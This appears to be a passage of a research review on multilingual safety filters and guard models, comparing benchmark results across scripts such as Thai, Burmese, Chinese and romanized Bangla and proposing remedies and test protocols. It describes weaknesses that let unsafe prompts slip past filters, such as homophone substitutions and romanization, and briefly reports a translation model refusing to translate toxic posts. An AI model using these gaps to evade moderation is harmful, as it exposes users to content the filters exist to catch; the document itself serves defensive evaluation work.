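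The researchers also calculated the ratio of each translation's token count to that of the English original and found almost no correlation between this ratio and $\tau$ (0.01). Prompts that grew more in translation were therefore not generally harder to handle safely. They counted tokens with OpenAI's tokenizer, so the counts may be wrong for the other companies' models.

More importantly, the correlation with $\tau$ can't rule out most of the ways text units could matter. The effect would appear in $\gamma$ if unmarked word boundaries made every Thai prompt slightly harder for every model, and in $\delta$ if they did so only for models with a poor Thai tokenizer.

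### Safety filters in Southeast Asia

Shan and Yang's benchmark, SEALSBench, covers five languages written without spaces between words (Thai, Lao, Khmer, Burmese and Chinese) and five others (English, Indonesian, Malay, Tagalog and Vietnamese). The larger Llama Guard and OpenAI's moderation service both caught fewer unsafe prompts outside English, but a smaller Llama Guard with one billion parameters caught 45% both in English and in the other languages.

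That equality does not mean the small model works well. Only 36% of the prompts it flagged were unsafe, which is also the share of unsafe prompts in the test set, so flagging prompts at random would have given the same result. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found the same problem on different data in *BABELSAFE*, with the model flagging 46% of unsafe prompts and 46% of safe ones.

Shan and Yang plot the scores for individual languages in a chart without giving the numbers. *SEA-Guard* (2026), which presents a family of guard models for the region, gives F1 scores for eight languages, including these six:

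| Filter | English | Vietnamese | Indonesian | Tamil | Thai | Burmese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Model Armor | 47.8 | 42.8 | 38.5 | 46.5 | 52.2 | 29.2 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 42.2 | 31.4 | 39.4 | 32.7 | 29.7 | 3.1 |
| SEA-Guard 4B | 79.6 | 80.1 | 80.2 | 78.3 | 81.0 | 77.0 |
| SEA-Guard 12B | 79.9 | 80.3 | 80.6 | 79.5 | 80.3 | 78.0 |

Neither Burmese nor Thai marks word boundaries, yet Burmese has the lowest score in every row and Thai has the highest in two. ShieldGemma scored 3.1 on Burmese with no false alarms, which means it labelled almost everything safe. The SEA-Guard models' Burmese scores are within three points of their English scores, but the models also flag about a quarter of safe prompts on average, compared with a tenth for Google Model Armor.

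*SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) includes prompts that people in the region wrote in local languages, which avoids translation errors. These are F1 scores by country:

| Filter | Thailand | Myanmar | Philippines | Malaysia | Indonesia | Vietnam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 91.1 | 90.2 | 97.9 | 89.7 | 94.2 | 92.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 81.5 | 85.3 | 90.1 | 83.9 | 87.8 | 85.9 |
| X-Guard | 39.4 | 69.0 | 39.7 | 57.9 | 74.4 | 64.5 |
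| Google Model Armor | 65.3 | 44.2 | 42.7 | 48.5 | 41.4 | 58.9 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 13.3 | 26.2 | 21.3 | 23.8 | 35.6 | 37.2 |

Four of the five filters did 3 to 10 points worse on average in Thailand and Myanmar than in the other four countries, while the fifth, Google Model Armor, did 7 points better. But each country has its own prompts, and some sets may be harder.

Comparing filters on the same prompts avoids this problem. X-Guard scored 30 points higher in Myanmar than in Thailand, while Google Model Armor scored 21 points lower in Myanmar. Both filters received the same unsegmented text, so the opposite results must come from differences in their training or design. Gemma 3, a general-purpose assistant, scored at least 81 everywhere, so a model doesn't need specialized safety training for the region to classify Thai and Burmese prompts fairly well.

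### Unsegmented languages and their closest matches

A fair test of the effect of word boundaries needs languages with similar amounts of training data. Vietnamese and Indonesian are reasonable matches for Thai, though both have more text online. In the SEA-Guard comparison, Thai scored higher than Vietnamese with Google Model Armor, slightly lower with ShieldGemma and about the same with SEA-Guard.

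Chinese and Japanese are most naturally compared with European languages and Korean. Zhao and colleagues wrote rules and test prompts in 12 languages, with separate versions for France and Canada, based on official AI regulations and policy documents. They then trained a guard model, BabelGuard, partly on this material. Its average F1 in Chinese and Japanese was within 0.01 of its average in the other 11 versions, which all use spaces between words. This was true for direct questions, disguised questions and chatbot answers. The prompts differ between languages, but if missing spaces greatly reduced performance, the difference would probably still have been visible.

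Burmese, Lao and Khmer are harder to match with a comparable language. Tamil is the closest language to Burmese in the table above, and every filter in it scored higher in Tamil than in Burmese. But Tamil has more text online, and Zawgyi, an encoding that competed with Unicode, may have damaged the Burmese training data. Lao and Khmer have no published scores precise enough for a comparison.

Yang, Roth and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLM Guardrails in Handling Multilingual Toxicity*, approached the question from the other side, by grouping languages by the amount of available text. Their high-resource group was Chinese, German and Russian, their medium group Arabic, Korean and Indonesian, and their low-resource group Bengali and Swahili. These are the F1 scores of a guard model called Aegis-Defensive:

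| Test set | English | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 85.0 | 82.6 | 77.9 | 66.7 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 69.3 | 63.9 | 61.0 | 52.2 |
| ToxicChat | 63.8 | 53.7 | 45.0 | 23.1 |

Chinese, the only language tested that is written without spaces between words, is in the group with the best scores outside English. The languages in the other two groups all use spaces, so scores fall steeply as resources decrease even where word boundaries are marked. An unusually high false alarm rate contributed to the low scores in Bengali and Swahili.

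The comparisons rule out a large penalty that affects every unsegmented script and every filter, but not a penalty of a few points. Only six major national languages are written without marking word boundaries, and three of them, Lao, Khmer and Burmese, are also short of training data. Nobody can yet say how much of the gap for these three comes from the script.

### Weighing the causes

A lack of suitable training is the best-supported cause of the gap, because researchers have changed the training without changing the text units. Shan and Yang started from SeaLLM, a language model for Southeast Asian languages. With only an instruction to act as a guard, it caught 15% of unsafe prompts. After training on about 14,800 labelled prompts, it caught 97%, and its F1 rose from 26 to 98. The tokenizer did not change, and the Thai and Khmer text still had no spaces between words.

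The size of the improvement is misleading because the safe prompts came from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, and the unsafe ones came from different datasets. The model could have learned to recognize the style of each source, as the Bangla classifier in the previous section may have done. The model scored high on this test with existing text units, but the experiment doesn't rule out that those units reduced its performance.

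Llama Guard 2 and 3 provide a second comparison because the models they are built on, Llama 3 and 3.1, use the same tokenizer. On MultiJail, Yang and colleagues found that the gap in F1 between English and other languages fell from 12.6 points in version 2 to 3.5 in version 3. Across all six test sets with both English and other languages, the average gap fell only from 5.8 points to 4.0, and it grew slightly on three of them. Meta changed both the underlying model and the safety training, so either change could have caused the improvement.

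Models' weak ability in some languages is also a likely cause, but it is hard to separate from tokenization. *The Token Tax* (2025) compared tokens per word with accuracy on questions in five subjects, including geography and economics. In all 50 combinations of model and subject, accuracy was lower in languages with more tokens per word, though the relationship was statistically significant in only 24. The paper notes that languages with little training text also tend to have more tokens per word, so the lack of text could cause both the high token counts and the low accuracy.

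*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) proposes that if a tokenizer splits the words for a dangerous idea into many fragments, the model may connect them only loosely with what it learned about refusing, so its safety training transfers badly. This hypothesis is plausible but unconfirmed. If it is right, text units are a link between scarce data and unsafe behaviour rather than a separate cause. In the Stanford study, GPT and Claude models were generally less safe outside English, while Grok and DeepSeek models were generally safer. Any such mechanism must therefore be weaker than the differences between companies' safety training.

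Translation errors and cultural differences matter most for individual prompts. A few bad translations can distort a ranking of harm categories, but they can't explain why two filters rank Thailand and Myanmar in opposite orders on the same locally written prompts.

Dividing the gap into percentages for each cause would be misleading, because the causes interact. A language with little text online gets fewer tokens in the vocabulary, fewer training examples and often worse machine translation. Adding more text could improve all three. In trained filters, scarce training data probably accounts for most of the gap between languages. Text units contribute mainly through the way tokenizers treat low-resource languages. In keyword filters, however, the lack of a word boundary can directly cause a miss.

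### Experiments that could separate the causes

Translating a prompt into many languages keeps little constant except its intended meaning. Other designs control more.

| Design | What stays the same | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| The same text with and without marked word boundaries | language, script, wording | how familiar the spacing is to the model |
| Two guard models with different tokenizers | training text, labels, model design | the amount of computation needed |
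| One language in two scripts | language, wording | tokens, and the amount of training text in each script |
| One tokenizer with different safety training | text units | style and quality of the added examples |

The first design takes little compute and doesn't require training a model. Researchers could add spaces between the words of labeled Thai prompts, so that อ่านหนังสือ ("read books") becomes อ่าน หนังสือ. Extra spaces look unusual in Thai, which could change a filter's decision, so a third version should have the same number of spaces in the wrong places, such as อ่านหนัง สือ. If correct spaces reduced the miss rate and misplaced ones didn't, the filter would be benefiting from the word boundaries. If both increased the miss rate, the unfamiliar spacing would be the more likely cause. Removing the spaces from English prompts would test the opposite change.

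The test would need more prompts than MultiJail has. Suppose adding spaces changes the filter's label for 10% of unsafe prompts, with 6.5% going from a miss to a catch and 3.5% the other way. The miss rate then falls by 3 percentage points. The standard error of this difference with $n$ prompts is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.10 - 0.03^2}{n}}$$

With 315 prompts, this is 1.8 points, so chance could easily hide the effect. With 900 prompts, it is about 1 point, and the effect would usually be clear.

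Training two guard models with different tokenizers would take more work but give stronger evidence. Regmi and colleagues compared Nepali language models after training on equal numbers of tokens and after training on equal amounts of text, which is a good template. Nobody seems to have done the same with a guard model and measured its miss rate.

Serbian may be a better choice than Bangla for the third design. Serbian speakers regularly use both Cyrillic and Latin letters, and a program can convert between the two alphabets almost perfectly. In Bangla, changing the script also adds spelling variation. Hindi and Urdu match less closely, since their everyday speech is similar but their formal vocabulary differs.

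### Languages and written forms missing from the benchmarks

Most of the main benchmarks leave out the languages where text units could matter most. The table includes PolyGuardPrompts, RTP-LX and Nvidia's Nemotron safety dataset, three common tests for guard models.

| Benchmark | Languages | Unsegmented languages included |
|---|---|---|
| MultiJail | 10 | Chinese, Thai |
| XSafety | 10 | Chinese, Japanese |
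| PolyGuardPrompts | 17 | Chinese, Japanese, Thai |
| RTP-LX | 28 | Chinese, Japanese, Thai |
| Nemotron | 9 | Chinese, Japanese, Thai |
| BabelSafe | 12 | Chinese, Japanese |
| SEALSBench | 10 | Chinese, Thai, Lao, Khmer, Burmese |

Of the seven benchmarks, only SEALSBench includes Lao, Khmer or Burmese, and none covers Tibetan. SEALSBench consists of English prompts translated by Google Translate. Machine translation produces standard spelling in standard Unicode, so the benchmark can't show how filters handle Zawgyi text, local slang or typing errors.

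Even when a benchmark includes the right languages, researchers often publish only an average. *SingGuard* (2026), for example, compares recent guard models on PolyGuardPrompts and RTP-LX without separating the languages. In its results, the largest Qwen3Guard model caught 35% of unsafe RTP-LX prompts when the model's "controversial" label counted as safe and 83% when it counted as unsafe. If a guard uses that label more often in some languages than in others, the choice between these two rules will also change the gap between those languages.

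These benchmarks cover the different written forms of a language even less. They mostly use each language's standard script, so a filter can score well in Hindi without being tested on romanized Hindi. The CSRT dataset does mix languages. However, GPT-4 created its 315 prompts by combining versions of the same MultiJail request in different languages, whereas ordinary bilingual writers usually mix two languages that they and their readers know.

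Training data often leaves out romanized text too. *IndicGuard* (Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) used Google Translate to create about 33,000 entries in each of ten South Asian languages, including Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Urdu. Translation into these languages normally produces native script, which may be why the resulting guard model missed about twice as many unsafe Bangla prompts after romanization in Kabir and colleagues' tests.

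## Remedies for filters that must read many writing systems

Some remedies change the text before a filter reads it, while others change the filter. Most reduce one kind of error but risk causing another, so an operator needs to know which errors a filter makes before choosing a remedy.

### A preprocessing pipeline

Mistakes can happen when software reads characters, finds words or recognizes a language. One remedy is a series of programs that prepare a text before classification:

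1. Detect the encoding, and convert Zawgyi text to Unicode.
2. Normalize the text.
3. Identify the script and the language.
4. Divide the text into words, or convert it to a phonetic form or to the language's usual script.
5. Classify the result.

The order of the steps matters because normalization can move combining marks according to their Unicode meaning, which could scramble Zawgyi text if it came first. Step 4 depends on the language identified in step 3, since a Thai segmentation program does not work for Khmer. The script is easy to identify, but identifying the language requires a statistical guess, which is hardest for short or romanized texts.

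Misidentifying a text's language can cause errors in later steps. In an invented example, a gardener asks in romanized Bangla, *Tober jonno mati kothay pabo?* ("Where can I get soil for a flowerpot?"). If the language identification program was trained on Bangla only in Bangla script, it might label the question as Indonesian, where *mati* means "dead" or "to die".

| Step | With the correct language | With the wrong language |
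|---|---|---|
| Detect the encoding | Unicode | Unicode |
| Normalize | no change | no change |
| Identify script and language | Latin, Bangla | Latin, Indonesian |
| Convert | টবের জন্য মাটি কোথায় পাব? | no conversion, since Indonesian uses Latin letters |
| Classify | safe | unsafe, because *mati* is on an Indonesian list of words about suicide |

The keyword filter in the last step works correctly, but it has the wrong list.

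Such errors accumulate across the four preparatory steps. If each step handles 95% of texts correctly and errors are independent, only about 81% of texts reach the classifier without an error. English text needs almost none of this preparation, so most of the errors would affect other languages and romanized text.

An operator can also classify the original text and block a message if the filter flags either version. Suppose the filter misses 30% of unsafe texts and flags 5% of safe ones in each version. If the errors were independent, the combination would miss only 9% of unsafe texts but flag almost 10% of safe ones. In practice, errors on two versions of the same text overlap, so both changes would be smaller. This wouldn't help the gardener, whose original question already contains *mati*. For short texts in an uncertain language, it may be safer to ignore language-specific keyword lists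 and use a multilingual classifier.

### Converting Chinese to sounds

Chinese writers can evade a keyword filter by replacing a character with one that sounds similar. For example, 辣鸡 (*làjī*, "spicy chicken") is a common substitute for 垃圾 (*lājī*, "garbage"), and both become *laji* in pinyin without tones. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome*, found such substitutions in Weibo posts about otome games, a genre of romance games aimed mainly at women. They propose a layer that converts text to pinyin and looks for matches with known vulgar terms.

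The researchers report no test of the layer that converts text to sounds. They expect that it and three other proposed modules could substantially reduce their detector's 19.8% miss rate on Weibo. Conversion to sounds would probably account for only part of any improvement. Among 4,013 different toxic expressions that the detector found on Weibo, 5.0% replaced characters with similar-sounding or similar-looking ones or with symbols. Another 6.6% were abbreviations such as *sb* for *shabi* ("idiot"), for which the researchers propose a separate table of expansions. Slang and memes made up 26.5%, and knowing how a slang term sounds doesn't reveal that it is an insult. Substitutions may be more common than these figures indicate, because the figures exclude posts that the detector missed.

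Matching by sound would also cause false alarms. A review of a spicy chicken dish would match "garbage", 草 ("grass") would match the swear word it often stands for, and 养胃 ("good for the stomach") would match the word for impotence. Comparing tones as well would prevent all three, but it would also let the insults through, because the writers who invented these substitutes ignored tones.

A program that converts characters to pinyin must still recognize words to choose the right pronunciation. The character 行, for example, is *xíng* in 行人 ("pedestrian") and *háng* in 银行 ("bank"). Replacing the whole text with pinyin would be risky, since the models that Yang, Cui and colleagues tested generally detected fewer toxic sentences when the toxic term was in pinyin. A safer design would use a phonetic match only to send a post to a classifier that reads the original characters.

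### Translating into English before filtering

Translating text into English lets an operator use English classifiers, which have more training data than classifiers for most other languages. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), a study from Meta and two universities, tested this approach on ten toxicity datasets in 17 languages. It measured AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a random toxic text a higher score than a random harmless one.

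The best combination of translator and English classifier beat the best available classifier for the original language in 13 of 16 languages. None of the original-language classifiers in that comparison had trained on posts from the same dataset. Translation did better in only three of seven languages when compared with a classifier that had. The first comparison slightly favours translation because there were more combinations to choose from, but translation still did better in 12 of 16 languages when the researchers used the same classifier for both approaches.

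Translation helped more in languages with more text online and better machine translation. It therefore tends to help least in the languages where filters most need help, and the researchers warn that it could widen the gap between languages.

Some translation models also refuse to translate toxic posts, as Llama 3.1 did in the study. An English classifier that receives "I can't translate that" instead of the post will probably label it harmless, so the filter misses the toxic post. After further training on translation, Llama translated every post in a manually checked sample of those it had refused. The training also raised AUC in 11 of 17 languages, mostly those with plenty of text. An operator who can't retrain the model could send refused posts to a reviewer.

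*A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) warns that translation can add or hide toxicity, and that errors are a particular risk in dialects and code-mixed text. A translation model also has to identify the words in a Thai or Burmese sentence. Translation therefore doesn't remove this problem, but moves it to a model that may handle the language better than the filter does.

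The study covered only one unsegmented language, Thai, and its datasets contain toxic posts rather than harmful requests to chatbots. An insult may still sound hostile after a poor translation, but one wrong verb can change the meaning of a request. In the Bengali version of MultiJail, for example, hot-wiring a car became warming it up.

### Models that read characters or bytes

Another remedy is to replace subword tokens with smaller units. *Token-free Models for Sarcasm Detection* (2025) describes three such models. CANINE reads characters and shortens the sequence before its main layers process it. ByT5 reads the bytes of UTF-8 text, and Charformer learns during training how to combine neighbouring characters. A newer design, the Byte Latent Transformer, groups bytes into patches of varying length. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) reports that this design matches token-based language models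 at large scale.

These designs don't need a fixed vocabulary that covers English better than Odia, or a pattern that cuts Hindi words at vowel signs. But they don't remove differences in encoding or spelling. The five ways of encoding Vietnamese *ợ* are still different byte sequences, and *kivabe* and *kibhabe* are still different spellings of the same Bangla word.

Reading bytes also takes more computation in some scripts. A Thai post has about three times as many bytes as an English post with the same number of characters, so a model that compares every byte with every other byte would make about nine times as many comparisons. Grouping bytes into patches reduces the number of comparisons.

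*Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026) found that byte-level models handled typing errors, unusual capitalization and formatting changes better than Llama 3.2 did. This is only weak evidence for other scripts, because two of the five kinds of distortion tested, random capitals and all capitals, don't exist in Thai, Chinese or Devanagari.

*TokSuite* (2025) tested a method that calculates a token-based model's predictions byte by byte, without retraining. The test used a model with Gemma 2's tokenizer and deliberately distorted text in several languages. With the method, the model came close to the best performer in the comparison, which used a different tokenizer, but did not match it. Processing 40 examples also took several hours instead of a few minutes.

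None of these experiments tested safety. A search for safety evaluations of character-level or byte-level models from 2025 and 2026 found none, so it is unknown whether such models would reduce a filter's misses or false alarms.

### Safe and unsafe examples in every language

The remedies with the most safety evidence change the training data. For romanized text, the clearest result comes from Kabir and colleagues, whose Bangla classifier did well on all three written forms only after training on all three. But adding languages or scripts carelessly can make a filter worse.

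*HaloGuard 1.0* describes an early version of its guard model, trained on data in which only the harmful prompts had been translated. The model learned to treat non-Latin script itself as a danger sign, so it rated the Chinese for "The weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe.

The developers wrote prompts in pairs, matching each harmful prompt with a harmless one on the same topic with similar vocabulary, such as a question about committing arson and one about investigating it. They translated both into 46 languages, so that neither the script nor the sensitive words would reveal which prompts were harmful.

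Harmful and safe examples are less evenly balanced than the developers describe. They report roughly equal numbers of each in every language, with small differences because translators refused 5% to 20% of the harmful prompts. Losing 20% of the harmful prompts from an even split would still leave 44% of the examples harmful, but the developers' figures put the harmful share at 25% for Chinese, Japanese and Korean and at no more than 36% for any group outside English.

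The table shows the results of the two model sizes on PolyGuardPrompts. The developers label the last two rows "Indic" and "Southeast Asian", but the benchmark has only one language from each group.

| Languages | Missed, 0.8B model | False alarms, 0.8B model | Missed, 4B model | False alarms, 4B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.3% | 22.1% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Ten other European languages | 1.0% | 16.2% | 1.3% | 12.7% |
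| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 1.4% | 22.5% | 1.9% | 17.6% |
| Arabic | 2.0% | 22.9% | 2.6% | 17.8% |
| Hindi | 5.8% | 68.5% | 9.3% | 60.7% |
| Thai | 8.7% | 62.7% | 12.0% | 52.6% |

The developers call the fix "only partial" because false alarm rates in every group are well above an English rate of 4.3%, but that English rate comes from different benchmarks. On PolyGuardPrompts, the rates for Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Arabic are within two percentage points of the rate for English, so the fix may have worked for those languages. It hasn't solved the problem in Hindi and Thai, where the smaller model flags about two thirds of safe prompts.

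Missing word boundaries don't explain these results, since Hindi has spaces between words and Chinese doesn't. The developers blame a low share of harmful training examples in the Indian and Southeast Asian languages, but the share is even lower in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, and a shortage of harmful examples would more naturally cause misses than false alarms. Neither the amount of training data nor the choice of translator explains the results well. The average share of examples per language is between 1.3% and 1.7% in every non-English group, and the same model translated both the Chinese and the Hindi examples.

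The underlying language model may handle Hindi and Thai less well, or the guard may still be flagging text because of its script. Testing the guard on a few hundred everyday remarks in each script, like the one about the weather, would help distinguish the two explanations. If it flagged even simple remarks in Hindi, the script would be the more likely cause.

Text units may also have affected the training data. To remove repetitive translations, a program deleted any in which fewer than 40% of the words were distinct or a pair of words occurred at least four times. It checked only translations of eight words or more. The developers don't explain how it counted words in Thai, Burmese or Chinese, which don't put spaces between words. If it split text at spaces, it would have skipped most prompts in these languages. The developers report that the program wrongly deleted nothing in Tamil, Czech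 or Greek, but all three languages put spaces between words.

HaloGuard's training data is balanced across 46 languages but does not include all their written forms. The Hindi examples, for instance, are all in Devanagari because the developers told the translator not to romanize. The developers also acknowledge that the model only partly covers prompts that mix languages.

### Transfer from a few languages to many

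Producing training data in dozens of languages is expensive. In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) trained a safety classifier on 13 languages and tested whether it would work in others. They started from XLM-R, a model pretrained on text in 100 languages. They translated MultiJail's prompts into all 100, averaged XLM-R's internal vectors for each language, and grouped languages with similar averages into eight clusters. For safety training, they chose one or two languages from each cluster that had plenty of text available.

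Across six test sets, the larger of the two models had an average F1 of 86.3 in English and between 82.6 and 86.3 in 11 languages absent from its safety training. Icelandic, which uses Latin letters and spaces between words, scored lowest, while Thai scored 84.7. In the smaller model, Thai scored lowest at 77.7, compared with 83.7 for English.

Training in the target language added little. A model trained on Assamese scored 84.7 in Assamese, and one trained on Hindi scored 83.9. For Sindhi, the Hindi-trained model did slightly better than one trained on Sindhi. Transfer also worked between very different writing systems. A model trained only on Hindi scored 85.1 on six East and Southeast Asian languages, and one trained only on Chinese scored 85.8.

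These averages may hide false alarms, which Bansal and Mishra don't report. HarmBench, one of their test sets, consists of harmful requests, so a filter that flagged everything would get a perfect score. The larger model scored 86.9 there in both English and Thai. JBB-Behaviors contains equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, so a filter that flagged everything would score 66.7. The larger model scored 78.1 there in English but 68.6 in Thai. The Thai score could mean that the model flags nearly every harmless request, or that it makes a moderate number of both false alarms and misses.

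CREST's tests outside English, like its training data, use machine translation. On Cultural Kaleidoscope, a benchmark of naturally collected text, the larger model scored 56.8, below the smaller model's 69.4. Good results on translated prompts are therefore weak evidence of how well CREST handles local slang or romanization.

### Local data in Singapore

*LIONGUARD 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter built for a single country, Singapore. People there often write Singlish, which mixes English with words from Chinese, Malay and other languages. An OpenAI embedding model, which the developers can't modify, converts each text into 3,072 numbers, and a small classifier uses them to predict the types of harm. The classifier has only 0.85 million parameters, and the developers can retrain it in less than two minutes. The Singapore government already uses the system.

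Training on local text worked much better than training on general safety data. Training only on Singaporean comments gave an average F1 of 80.3, compared with 45.3 for only public English datasets and 81.5 for both together.

The training set contains almost no text entirely in Chinese, Malay or Tamil. Even so, the filter scored between 78 and 88 in Chinese and Malay on RabakBench, a Singaporean benchmark, not far below its 88.1 in Singlish. The embedding model evidently gives similar meanings similar representations across these languages. It works less well for Tamil, where the filter scored 66.6 and Google Model Armor scored 73.4. When Tan and colleagues replaced the embedding model with one from Cohere, the Tamil score dropped to 3.8. A local filter can therefore be weak in particular languages because of a model its developers don't control.

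A version trained only on Singlish scored 50.9 in Tamil, but the score fell to 23.1 when the researchers added Malay and Tamil machine translations of the same comments to the training data. After reading some of the translations, they suspected that the translator had removed the toxicity or misunderstood the context. CREST may have avoided this problem because its training text contained less slang, or its machine-translated tests may have hidden the problem.

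Random changes to capitals, punctuation and letters lowered the filter's F1 in Singlish by only 1.5 points. The researchers didn't run the same test with misplaced vowel signs in Tamil. When native speakers tried to fool the filter with 391 test cases, it beat five other safety models in Chinese and Malay but was again weaker in Tamil.

### A test protocol for written forms

Comparing these remedies properly would require the same items in every written form. The Bangla benchmark of Kabir and colleagues comes close, but nobody checked its romanized and code-mixed prompts by hand. A fuller test would work like this:

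1. Ask native speakers to write unsafe and safe items. Pair each unsafe item with a safe one that uses the same sensitive words, and add everyday remarks about subjects such as the weather.
2. Put every item into each common written form. Software can produce different encodings exactly, but several people should write the romanized and mixed versions so that spellings vary naturally.
3. Have at least two other native speakers check that each version sounds natural and keeps the original meaning and label.
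4. Choose the filter's threshold before the test and use it for every form.
5. Report the miss rate and false alarm rate for each form, along with the number of items.

The forms depend on the language.

| Language | Forms to test |
|---|---|
| Bangla | Bangla script, romanized, mixed with English |
| Burmese | Unicode, Zawgyi, with and without zero width spaces |
| Thai | usual spacing, spaces between words, romanized |
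| Vietnamese | single code points, separate combining marks, no accents |
| Chinese | simplified, traditional, pinyin, similar-sounding characters |

Test prompts from native speakers can reveal problems that translated ones miss. On the 63 MultiJail prompts in the Bangla benchmark, romanization reduced the language models' rate of appropriate responses from 83% to 64%. On 108 prompts based on Bangladeshi court records and news reports, the rate was 54% in Bangla script and barely changed after romanization. Testing only translated prompts in Bangla script would have made the models look much safer on local subjects than they are.

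Another language model can't always replace the native speakers in step 3. HaloGuard's developers used one to check whether translations kept their harmful intent. In a trial with Amharic, it rejected 29 of 30 translations that manual review found to be accurate, so the developers turned the check off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba.

Because each item appears in every form, testers can count how often the filter's answer changes. Let $a$ be the number of unsafe items that the filter catches in native script but misses in romanized form, and let $b$ be the number with the opposite result. McNemar's test, which Kabir and colleagues used, calculates

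$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|a-b|-1)^2}{a+b}$$

If the written form made no difference, a value above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time. With 400 unsafe items, $a = 60$ and $b = 20$, the miss rate rises by 10 percentage points and the value is 19, which is strong evidence of an effect. With $a = 30$ and $b = 20$, the value is only 1.6. The same calculation works for false alarms on the safe items.

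Testers should also report the share of items that the filter labels correctly in every form. The Bangla classifier labelled 82% of prompts correctly in all three forms, compared with 35% to 46% for the six language models.

Testers should save the text after each step of a pipeline. If the filter blocks the gardener's question about soil, testers will see from the saved output that the language program made the mistake, and that a better classifier or a longer list of Bangla keywords wouldn't fix it.
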